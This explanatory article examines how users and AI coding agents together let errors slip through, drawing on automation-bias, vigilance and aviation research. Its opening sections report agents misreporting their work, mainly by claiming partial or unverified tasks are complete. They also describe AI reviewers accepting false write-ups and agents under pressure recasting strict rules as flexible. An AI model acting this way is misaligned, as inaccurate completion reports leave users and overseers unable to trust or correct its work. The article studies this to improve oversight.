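# Mutual momentum between human operators and AI agents as a source of unchecked errors

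## Why neither the user nor the agent may check the work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files and running commands. Programmers now give agents much of their work and accept or reject the results. Errors can get through when the person wants to move on to the next task, the agent tends to treat the current one as finished, and neither tests the result, although either could. "Mutual momentum" is a descriptive label for this pattern, not an established term. Most research covers either the person's side or the agent's, but not both.

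Suppose the owner of a small web shop asks a coding agent to add discount codes to the checkout page. The agent edits three files, gets approval to install a software package, and runs the shop's existing tests. It then reports, "Done. Discount codes now work at checkout, and all tests pass." The owner answers "Great, next" and asks for a new confirmation email. Nobody has typed a discount code into the page. The tests did pass, but they were written before the shop had discount codes, so they could not have detected, for example, a bug that takes the discount off twice whenever a customer reloads the page.

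The owner is the user, the person who gives the agent its task and accepts or rejects the result. The request to install the package was a permission prompt, which asked the user to approve one action before the agent took it. The closing message was a completion report, the agent's account of what it did, checked and achieved. The double discount is a silent defect, an error that triggers no failed test, warning or crash in the existing checks. In a larger team, the new code would probably have gone into a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that others can review before someone merges it. A colleague might also have tried the page.

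Verification is any act that could reveal an error in the work, such as running a targeted test, reading the code or comparing it with the requirements. By this standard, the old tests did not verify the discount codes. Much of the everyday checking that users do is only slightly better. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted scientists' descriptions of how they check code from an AI assistant. Of these descriptions, 52.8 percent mentioned running the code to see that it produced no errors, 22.5 percent mentioned inspecting the output and 19.4 percent mentioned reading the code. A run without errors rules out a crash, but it would not have exposed the double discount.

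### Two pulls and two links

Users tend to want to move on to the next task. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said that how closely they checked its output depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system. They checked less after it had done well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. Some skipped checks on purpose, while others realized they had skipped them only when an output turned out to be wrong.

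The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and also when they thought well of AI. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and 99.1 percent said they had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later proved to contain a subtle bug. Those who read the code carefully reported fewer such bugs, though a survey cannot establish that careful reading was the reason.

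Older research on automation supplies three terms for the user's side:

- Automation bias is relying on an automated aid in place of one's own search for evidence, so that its errors and omissions become one's own.
- Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has been working well.
- The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch grows, an effect that *Beyond detection rate* traces to Mackworth's experiments with a clock hand.

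The shop owner who relied on "all tests pass" instead of trying the page showed automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, following earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, calls this form of it an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

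AI agents tend to produce a finished-looking result and declare the task done, whether or not it is. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58 percent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming that partial or unverified work was complete. The data include only episodes in which the developer objected, so they omit false reports that the developer believed.

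Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay about work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 models, both since superseded, describes the same tendency on long and hard-to-check tasks. When the user asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the agent typically answered at once that it had not, though its completion report had left this out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests, but does not test, that one cause may be training that rewards the appearance of completion.

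Either pull alone would leave the other party's check in place. The trouble comes from two links between them.

One reason the user may not check is that a confident report from the agent makes an error seem less likely. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) isolates the effect of a lower expected error rate on checking, although the reviewer was an AI model, not a person. The reviewer checked short business briefs against company filings. When its instructions put the drafter's error rate at a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs. When its instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through.

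A longer report won't necessarily get the user to check the work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance only where it changes that balance. By this reasoning, a page of prose about the discount codes would do little to help the shop owner check them, and a test code to paste into the checkout page would help more.

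A user's signs of hurry, such as "great, next" or a queue of new requests, may also make the agent less likely to test its work. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from agents stopped by time limits rather than agents working with users who sound impatient. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), three coding agents wrote software tests under different time limits. On Java tasks, they averaged 7.5 rounds of interaction with 60 seconds and 18.4 with 300 seconds. The shorter limit often cut them off before they had validated and repaired their work.

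*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) studied something closer to impatience by putting language-model agents into timed negotiations. The agents closed more deals when reminded at every turn to act with urgency than when given a numerical countdown, so wording alone can change how such agents behave. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) scores agents' written reasoning for a related pattern, in which an agent notes the urgency and then recasts a strict rule as a flexible guideline. "Always run the tests" is such a rule. Still, negotiation is not coding, and it is plausible but unproven that a user's hurry makes an agent test less. A direct trial would vary only the user's tone and count the tests the agent runs.

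### When skipping a check is reasonable

Checking everything is not the answer. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that tests as the default for every output create work that many interactions do not warrant. A sensible user checks when

P(defect given the report) × loss > cost of checking.

The first term is the probability that work with such a report contains a defect. The loss is what the user saves by finding the defect now rather than later. In the web shop example, suppose that typing in a code and reloading the page takes one minute. If the chance of a defect is 5 percent and a defect would mean three hours of refunds, the expected loss is nine minutes, and skipping the check was a mistake. If the agent had only reworded a heading, with a 1 percent chance of an error that takes ten minutes to fix, the expected loss would be six seconds, and the owner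 could reasonably skip the check. These figures are invented.

A missed defect alone therefore does not show that the user was careless. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) make the same point about machine operators in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. The usual definitions of complacency require monitoring below some normative rate, and shifting attention away from a very reliable system can be rational.

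Lijo's model also accounts for the defects that real checks miss and the time that repairs take. Checking takes κ minutes on average to find an existing defect. Repairing a defect found now takes R minutes, while one that escapes takes up c minutes later. The first minute of checking has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding an existing defect, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of a defect exceeds κ/(c − R). If the search takes 5 minutes, the repair takes 10 and an escaped defect takes up 600, the threshold is about 0.85 percent.

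The model can also be used to estimate how much time misplaced trust wastes. Suppose a user with the same time parameters believes the agent errs a tenth as often as it does, but the agent is bad enough that the user still checks a little. The user saves about 12 minutes per task at first, but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the time later lost to the extra defects is counted.

The rule therefore depends on how accurately the user estimates the probability, and a run of good results is weaker evidence than it feels. Lijo calculates that a user would need 352 audited drafts with no failures to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below the 0.85 percent threshold. By the same formula, ten clean results in a row rule out only error rates above about 26 percent, and they count only if they were audited, not if they merely raised no complaint.

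*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that users can trust an agent's report that it did not finish far more than its report that it did.

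A user can also estimate the probability of an error correctly and still check too little, because the loss falls on someone else. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against personal gains and losses, while the employer has more at stake. Even without any bias, the worker may rationally hand over the task and check nothing, which harms the employer. A very small difference in skill at finding errors can separate a worker who checks from one who does not. If a silent defect loses a company ten hours and the developer who accepted it only one, the developer starts to check at a probability ten times too high for the company.

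### What happens when one check depends on the other

A second invented calculation combines the two links. An agent completes 100 tasks, and 20 of the results contain a defect at first. The agent's checks miss 30 percent of the defects, and it repairs the ones it finds, so 6 remain when it reports success. The user's check misses 40 percent of those, which leaves 2.4.

If the user skips half of the checks because of the confident reports, the user's miss rate rises to 70 percent, the average of 40 percent for the checks done and 100 percent for those skipped. If the user's hurry also leads the agent to test less, the agent's miss rate might rise to 50 percent.

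| Situation | Agent misses | User misses | Defects that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check as usual | 30% | 40% | 2.4 |
| User skips half the checks | 30% | 70% | 4.2 |
| User skips half, and the agent tests less | 50% | 70% | 7.0 |

The user's skipping alone adds 1.8 surviving defects, and the agent's weaker testing alone would add 1.6. Together they add 4.6 rather than 3.4 because the two effects multiply.

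The same figures show how a reasonable decision to skip a check can become a mistake without the user noticing. Suppose the check takes 5 minutes, catches 60 percent of defects, and saves two hours for each one it catches. While the agent tests properly, 6 percent of its "done" reports hide a defect, so a check saves an average of 0.06 × 0.6 × 120, or about 4.3 minutes, which is less than it takes. If the agent then tests less, partly because of the user's own hurry, and 10 percent of the reports hide a defect, a check saves 7.2 minutes and is worth doing. But the completion report may read exactly as it did before, so the user keeps skipping the check.

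Even the 2.4 in the first row is an optimistic estimate. Multiplying 30 percent by 40 percent is correct only if the two checks are independent, meaning the user is no worse at finding the defects the agent missed than at finding defects in general. But some defects are hard for anyone to find. Suppose 10 of the 20 are easy and 10 are hard. The agent misses 10 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones, while the user misses 20 percent and 60 percent. The averages are still 30 and 40 percent, but 3.2 defects survive. If the user overlooks everything the agent overlooked, all 6 of those defects survive. A user comes close to this by rerunning the agent's own tests, or by reading its report and finding it convincing.

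*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this problem with AI workers that vote on an answer and a verifier that can overrule them. The verifier errs in 2 percent of ordinary cases. When the workers share a failure, the verifier's error rate is set at 2, 50 or 100 percent. At the middle setting, the verifier is wrong half the time in the cases where the workers most need correcting, yet if those cases make up a tenth of the total, its overall error rate is only 6.8 percent, which sounds tolerable.

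Using a second AI agent as the reviewer does not necessarily solve this problem. Redwood Research found such reviewers useful on fairly straightforward work, particularly when they were told to distrust existing write-ups. On harder work, reviewers sometimes read the first agent's write-up and wrongly concluded that the task had succeeded, occasionally even after the user had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. The shop owner can check more easily, without relying on the agent's account, by entering a discount code, reloading the page and looking at the price.

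## Watching for rare signals: the Mackworth clock test

Even a user who checks an agent's work will not catch the same share of defects every time. Psychologists have studied since the Second World War how the share of signals people catch depends on how long they watch and how rare the signals are. Their experiments cover only the user's side, because a clock hand does not report on its work as an agent does.

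During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared as small blips on a radar screen. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the observers were motivated and well trained, yet they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he published his first experiments in 1948.

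### The experiment

Mackworth reduced the radar watch to a single black pointer on a blank clock face. According to Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories, the pointer moved 0.3 inch along the rim every second and occasionally jumped 0.6 inch instead. In sessions of up to two hours, participants pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, which would be one in every hundred moves.

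According to the National Academies, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined slowly for the rest of the two hours. This pattern, with most of the loss coming early, is the original form of the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also found that interrupting the watch improved detection, but telling people in advance which part mattered most did not. A 30-minute break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Another group did worse overall because they were waiting for a telephone message while they watched, but their detection rose sharply when the message came, after an hour, and urged them to try harder. A third group had a second display with an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

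Later work confirmed the shape of the curve but raised doubts about its size. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies on common graphs. With stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed partly to tired eyes, so some of Mackworth's decline may have had little to do with attention. Teichner also sharply criticized the data. Few experimenters had given participants enough practice or measured how well they detected the signal before the watch began, and averaging over 10 to 30 minutes hid the steepest part of the decline.

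### Less able to see, or less willing to report

A watcher may miss a double jump because they could not tell it from an ordinary move, or because they half noticed something and let it pass. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits.

The theory assumes that every move of the pointer leaves an impression of some strength. Double jumps leave stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the watcher presses the key when an impression exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of signals that the watcher reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-signals that the watcher reports by mistake:

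d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. A positive c means the watcher leans toward answering "nothing there". The table shows three different reasons why an invented watcher's hit rate could fall from 85 to about 75 percent.

| Situation | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
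| Start of the watch | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, less willing to report | 0.75 | 0.02 | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| Later, less able to see | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Later, not attending 12 percent of the time | 0.748 | 0.044 | 2.37 | 0.52 |

If the false-alarm rate drops to 2 percent as the hit rate falls, d' (sensitivity) barely changes while c (response bias) more than doubles. The watcher detects signals about as well as before but wants stronger evidence before pressing the key. If false alarms double instead, the same fall in hits reflects a loss of sensitivity.

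When a watcher's attention lapses, they don't press the key at all, so hits and false alarms both fall. The formulas then produce a lower d' and a higher c, even though neither changed while the person was attending. Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out in *The vigilance decrement* that such lapses are hard to tell from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what causes the decline in detections. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers' criterion became stricter, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that observers lost sensitivity. By the late 1970s, a stricter criterion was the favored explanation. Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that it almost always accounted for at least part of the decline and often for all of it. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues then found that sensitivity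 fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions.

Part of that fall may be an artefact, because watchers in these experiments make so few false alarms. If d' stays at 4 while the hit rate falls from 85 to 75 percent, the true false-alarm rate falls from about 0.15 to 0.04 percent. In 200 uneventful moves, most watchers would make no false alarms at either stage. The experimenter would then see hits fall while false alarms stay at zero, and would calculate a loss of sensitivity even though d' had not changed.

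Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in words for other animals, which tempted participants into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers analysed all the words together. When they compared only the targets with the tempting words, the decline disappeared but the stricter criterion remained. Klein and Feltmate think it would be a mistake to conclude that sensitivity never falls. They seem right about hard discriminations at high speed, but the shift in criterion is the more robust finding.

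It also has a fairly innocent explanation. Experimenters usually give participants a short practice period with far more signals than the real watch will contain, so people start out expecting too many signals and become stricter as they learn how few there are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this account. If this account is correct, part of the decrement is a reasonable adjustment to experience, much like a user's decision to check less after an agent has done well.

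### Why people get worse at watching

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main explanations for the decline in vigilance. The oldest one still widely used is that watching is hard work and drains a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. Two findings support this explanation. Several studies found a steeper decline in more demanding tasks, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse.

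According to underload theories, by contrast, watching is too dull to hold people's attention, so they drift into performing the task mindlessly or thinking about something else. People do report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and in some experiments they performed worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, which is hard to explain by simple depletion. In one experiment, performance fell under both low and high mental load but not under moderate load. This result would reconcile the two theories, but it does not always replicate.

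A third explanation is that mental resources stay constant, but executive control, the ability to keep those resources on the chosen task, weakens with time. On this account, the mind wanders by default and people become less able to stop it. If so, they should also get worse at other tests of control during the same session. The evidence is thin so far. One study found a significant but small correlation between the decline in vigilance and the decline in control, and another found no decline in control.

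The opportunity-cost model treats the decline as closer to a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. People weigh the benefit of continuing against the other things they could be doing, and reduce their effort as the alternatives start to look better. This is the closest match to a user's wish to move on. The model would also explain why rewards improve performance, though only briefly, and why Mackworth's participants recovered when the telephone rang. A sentence of encouragement can make a task seem more worthwhile, but it is hard to see how it could restore a depleted resource.

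Even this evidence does not settle the matter, because a hybrid theory could explain both the depletion and the sudden recovery. It supposes that the brain holds an energy reserve and draws on it only when the task seems worth it. The effect of the rest break fits nearly every theory. Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to prevail, and they complain that researchers tend to design experiments around the theory they favour. A more telling test would give two groups the same monitoring task and vary only how attractive the next activity was. Depletion theory predicts the same decline in both groups, while opportunity cost theory predicts a steeper decline in the group with the more attractive next activity.

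### When there is rarely anything to find

People also miss rare things even when they haven't been on a long, unbroken watch. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for a target. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

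*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model in which searchers have one threshold for calling an item a target and another for giving up the search, and can go wrong at either. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before saying they have found one. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz confirmed that rarity shifts this criterion but not sensitivity. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect.

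In several kinds of task, including spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, the effect unexpectedly appeared only when people got feedback after each decision on whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers makes people too strict about what counts as a signal. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes start to count doubtful cases as members of the rare category.

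If hearing no complaints about work they accepted affects users of agents as feedback affects participants in the laboratory, it should make them stricter about what counts as a problem. This is a conjecture, because the experiments gave participants actual feedback.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of the displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else. The group with rare targets missed a larger share of them, and mind wandering accounted for more than half of the difference in most of the analyses.

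The participants received no feedback, so the effect can occur without it. The result also fits the inattentive watcher in the table, whose lapses look partly like a stricter criterion. But the result relies on participants' reports of their own thoughts, and the 10 percent target rate is far higher than the rate in cancer screening.

The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that raised detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the long stretches of rare ones, and it also raised false alarms. Rewards can help people find rare targets, but when reward and rarity have opposing effects, the effect of rarity is stronger, according to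 *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

### From a clock hand to an agent's work

The decline over time applies only partly to work with agents. A user who reviews finished work sets the pace, which Hemmerich and colleagues list as helpful, and can stop whenever attention flags. The user also has much more to look at than a pointer on a blank clock face. The National Academies describe experiments by Adams and his associates with 6 to 36 sources of signals, in which performance hardly fell over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. One study of mammogram reading found no fall in sensitivity over time.

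Drivers of automated cars also get worse at noticing critical events as a trip goes on, so Hancock goes too far in arguing that laboratories create the decrement by forcing people to keep watch. Answering a long run of permission prompts is more like watching Mackworth's clock than reviewing code is, and in an experiment with 1,053 people, detection fell over a session of such prompts.

A double jump always looks the same, whereas a defect in an agent's work can be a wrong formula or a missing feature, so the user has to work out what would count as a defect before looking for one. Measures such as d' and c suit a narrow question repeated many times, such as whether to approve a command. They are much less informative about an open-ended review, in which the user may never ask the question that would expose the defect.

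The effect of rarity should carry over better, because it applies to separate decisions and does not require an unbroken watch. It also becomes more of a problem as agents improve. Suppose an agent used to produce 500 defective results in every 1,000 and now produces 10. At the miss rates from the baggage experiment, the user would have missed 35 defects before and would miss 3 now. The better agent is still far safer to use, but a user who expected to keep missing only 7 percent would predict 0.7 missed defects, less than a quarter of the real number. Miss rates for code may be quite different from those for pictures of luggage, but a user who measured their own miss rate on a bad agent would be wrong to assume that it stays the same with a good one.

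## Pilots and automated aids in flight simulators

Mackworth's volunteers had to find every double jump themselves, whereas a pilot usually watches alongside a machine that catches most problems first. A user reading a completion report is in a similar position to the pilot. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have used simple flight simulators to study how such help affects a person's own checking. Their experiments mainly concern the user's side, but they also cover part of the machine's effect on the user, because an aid's signals affect where people look. They don't include anything like an agent that tests less when its user is in a hurry.

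### Complacency needs a competing task

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of automation complacency. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated routine that monitored four gauges. When the routine caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the routine fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

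Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half of the constant group, the routine caught 14 of them in every block, and for the other half it caught 9. For the variable group, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group did better in all 11 that followed. On average, the variable group detected 82 percent of the routine's failures, while the constant group detected 33 percent.

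The routine caught about 72 percent of malfunctions on average in both groups. At those detection rates, the person and the routine together would have caught about 95 percent in the variable group and 81 percent in the constant group.

It made no significant difference whether the constant routine missed two malfunctions per block or seven. The researchers suggest that people form a view of a device early and do not revisit it while the device keeps behaving the same way. With only 24 participants in total, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. When the routine stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

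In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the routine's reliability varied. An aid with constant reliability therefore led people to neglect the gauges only when they had other work to do.

They were also following instructions to focus on that other work, which explains some of the neglect. This fits Merritt and colleagues' point that moving attention away from a reliable system can be rational. A user who starts on the next request while an agent finishes the last one is in the position of the people with three tasks, while a user who stops to examine only the result is closer to the people with one.

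### Missing what the aid misses, and following it when it is wrong

The gauge experiments measured errors of omission, like the shop owner's failure to notice a double discount that no test had flagged. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid even though other instruments contradict it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on both kinds of error in 1999, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

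Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

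| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | No aid to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed them 65 percent of the time, even though the information they needed to catch the errors was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six.

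Even so, the aid improved the overall score. Its users gave 11.2 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 ordinary events and 6.2 fewer on the other 12. These figures assume, as the totals imply, that the unaided group received full marks for the six wrong instructions it never saw. By this count, the aid did net harm only if a mistake on those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one. The simulator gave every event the same weight. In software, a defect that the agent's report hides may well do several times as much harm as one it reveals, because the hidden defect can stay in use for months.

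Users of the aid estimated its reliability at about 82 percent when it was actually 94 percent, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain their errors. A user who knows that agents make mistakes may still fail to look for them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested whether people who follow a wrong instruction ignore the contrary evidence or never look at it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and the gauges. On average they favoured neither source, and they mostly chose whichever was more reliable. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, because the students weighed the evidence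 sensibly when they were shown it.

This is encouraging for anyone designing a way to review an agent's work, but people imagining an emergency don't have to use a joystick or handle competing tasks. Showing people the evidence may not always be enough either. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated cockpits with computer displays, the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

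### A second person, and a sense of responsibility

Skitka also tested whether a second crew member would help. The experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, using the same simulator and the same kinds of failure. Some participants learned that they could check the aid's instructions, others learned that they had to, and a third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

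Participants made an average of 1.85 errors of omission out of six, and neither the second person nor any of the other measures changed that number significantly. If two people each missed 31 percent of the silent events independently, both would miss only about 10 percent, or 0.6 of the six. Pairs missed far more than that, perhaps because the co-pilots too had another task, a sheet of 75 multiplication problems.

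Only the explanation of the two errors reduced errors of commission, from an average of 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59. The order to check every instruction and the "Verify" label had no significant effect. Even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and it may just show that careful people both feel responsible and check. These results give little reason to expect that a policy naming the user as responsible for an agent's code will get the code checked.

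### How an uneventful outcome reinforces the habit

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, combines complacency and automation bias in one model. The model starts with a person's readiness to rely on an aid, which depends on how reliable and consistent the aid has been, the person's attitude to technology, and how much other work there is. Someone ready to rely on the aid moves attention away from information that could contradict it. They look at the gauges less often, or look without taking much in, and so know less about what is happening.

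Usually the aid is right, so the person saves effort without visible harm and becomes more willing to rely on it next time. If the aid fails and the person sees the consequences, they trust it less and pay more attention, at least for a while. If it fails while the person is inattentive, they may miss a problem the aid did not report, which is an error of omission, or follow an instruction that a glance at the gauges would have refuted, which is an error of commission.

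The 1993 experiment fits this account in that the gap between the groups grew with time. Most of the routine's failures had no visible consequence for the constant group, because a participant who missed a malfunction received no message and the fault corrected itself after ten seconds. This would explain why a routine that missed seven malfunctions per block produced about as much complacency as one that missed two, even though more failures should have led participants to check more often.

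Silent defects have the same effect on a user's experience. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's results contain a defect, and the user learns of only one defect in five. A user who checks nothing will notice defects in 1 percent of tasks and may reasonably conclude that the agent produces them a fifth as often as it does. These numbers are invented, but undiscovered defects always make an agent look more reliable than it is, because the user counts them as successes.

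People also learn the wrong lesson from decisions that happened to turn out well. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment by Walmsley and Gilbey in which pilots judged other pilots' decisions to fly. The information available before the flight was the same in each case, but participants rated the decision much more harshly when the flight ended in a crash. The researchers worry that pilots who fly in bad weather without an accident will come to think the decision was wise.

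Experience does not reliably break the cycle. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In Skitka's study, however, explaining the errors reduced one type by about a third.

### Pressing on with a plan

None of these experiments gave participants a destination they wanted to reach. Aviation researchers call it a plan continuation error when a crew continues with a plan after conditions have changed enough to call for a different one, for example by landing in a storm instead of diverting. Research on these errors is the closest aviation evidence on a user's wish to finish, but it covers only the human side of mutual momentum.

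*Continuation Bias* cites an analysis of 37 accidents in which almost 75 percent of the tactical decision errors were decisions to continue with the original plan despite signs against it. It also describes Dekker's explanation that the early evidence for the plan was so strong that later warnings get less weight. General Aviation News (2013) reports on a NASA study in which almost half of the accidents involved continuation bias, and adds that the bias grows stronger as the pilot nears the destination.

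Accident records cannot establish how much nearness matters, because they leave out flights on which a crew continued and landed safely. They also don't show why a crew continued. In *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, Wiegmann and Goh (2000) compared pilots who continued a simulated flight into bad weather with pilots who diverted, looking for differences in situation assessment, risk perception and motivation. The remedy depends on the reason, since a pilot who misreads the clouds needs better information, but one who reads them correctly and badly wants to arrive may need a rule set in advance.

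Another simulator experiment varied how far pilots of small aircraft had flown before they met bad weather. Pilots broke visual flight rules in nearly half of the flights. Those who had come a long way were more inclined to continue in a coastal scenario, where they could try to stay below the cloud, but the effect of distance was limited. Pilots who continued also perceived the danger differently and tolerated more of it than those who turned back, and they tended to be more active and better qualified.

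A further experiment gave some pilots a financial incentive to finish the flight and varied whether the bad weather came early or late. The pilots with the incentive continued longer than the others when the weather came early. If people continue because they hate to waste what they have already invested, the money should have mattered most late in the flight. The researcher took the result as support for the view that pilots misjudge the situation because they rely too much on what they learned before. But the money did make a difference, so motivation must matter to some extent.

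Together, the experiments support a modest effect of wanting to finish, but they do not settle whether that wish grows steadily towards the end. A user about to accept an agent's last change may feel a similar wish. The user probably has less reason to resist it, because the consequences may fall on colleagues or customers, whereas a pilot who presses on shares the danger.

### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

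Pilots who want to arrive are not necessarily short of time. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested time pressure directly in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round.

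The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To measure automation bias, the researchers used the 25 percent tumour content that a common DNA test requires as a threshold. They counted cases in which an expert working alone had been on the correct side of this threshold but moved to the wrong side with the AI, whose estimate was also wrong.

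This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7 percent, with 19 in each time condition. The AI also led experts to correct 29 wrong decisions. Among decisions that changed, its advice therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average. The 7 percent includes estimates where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate was higher among cases where the error was possible. However, some experts might have changed their minds without the AI, and the study could not rule this out because nobody judged the images twice without it.

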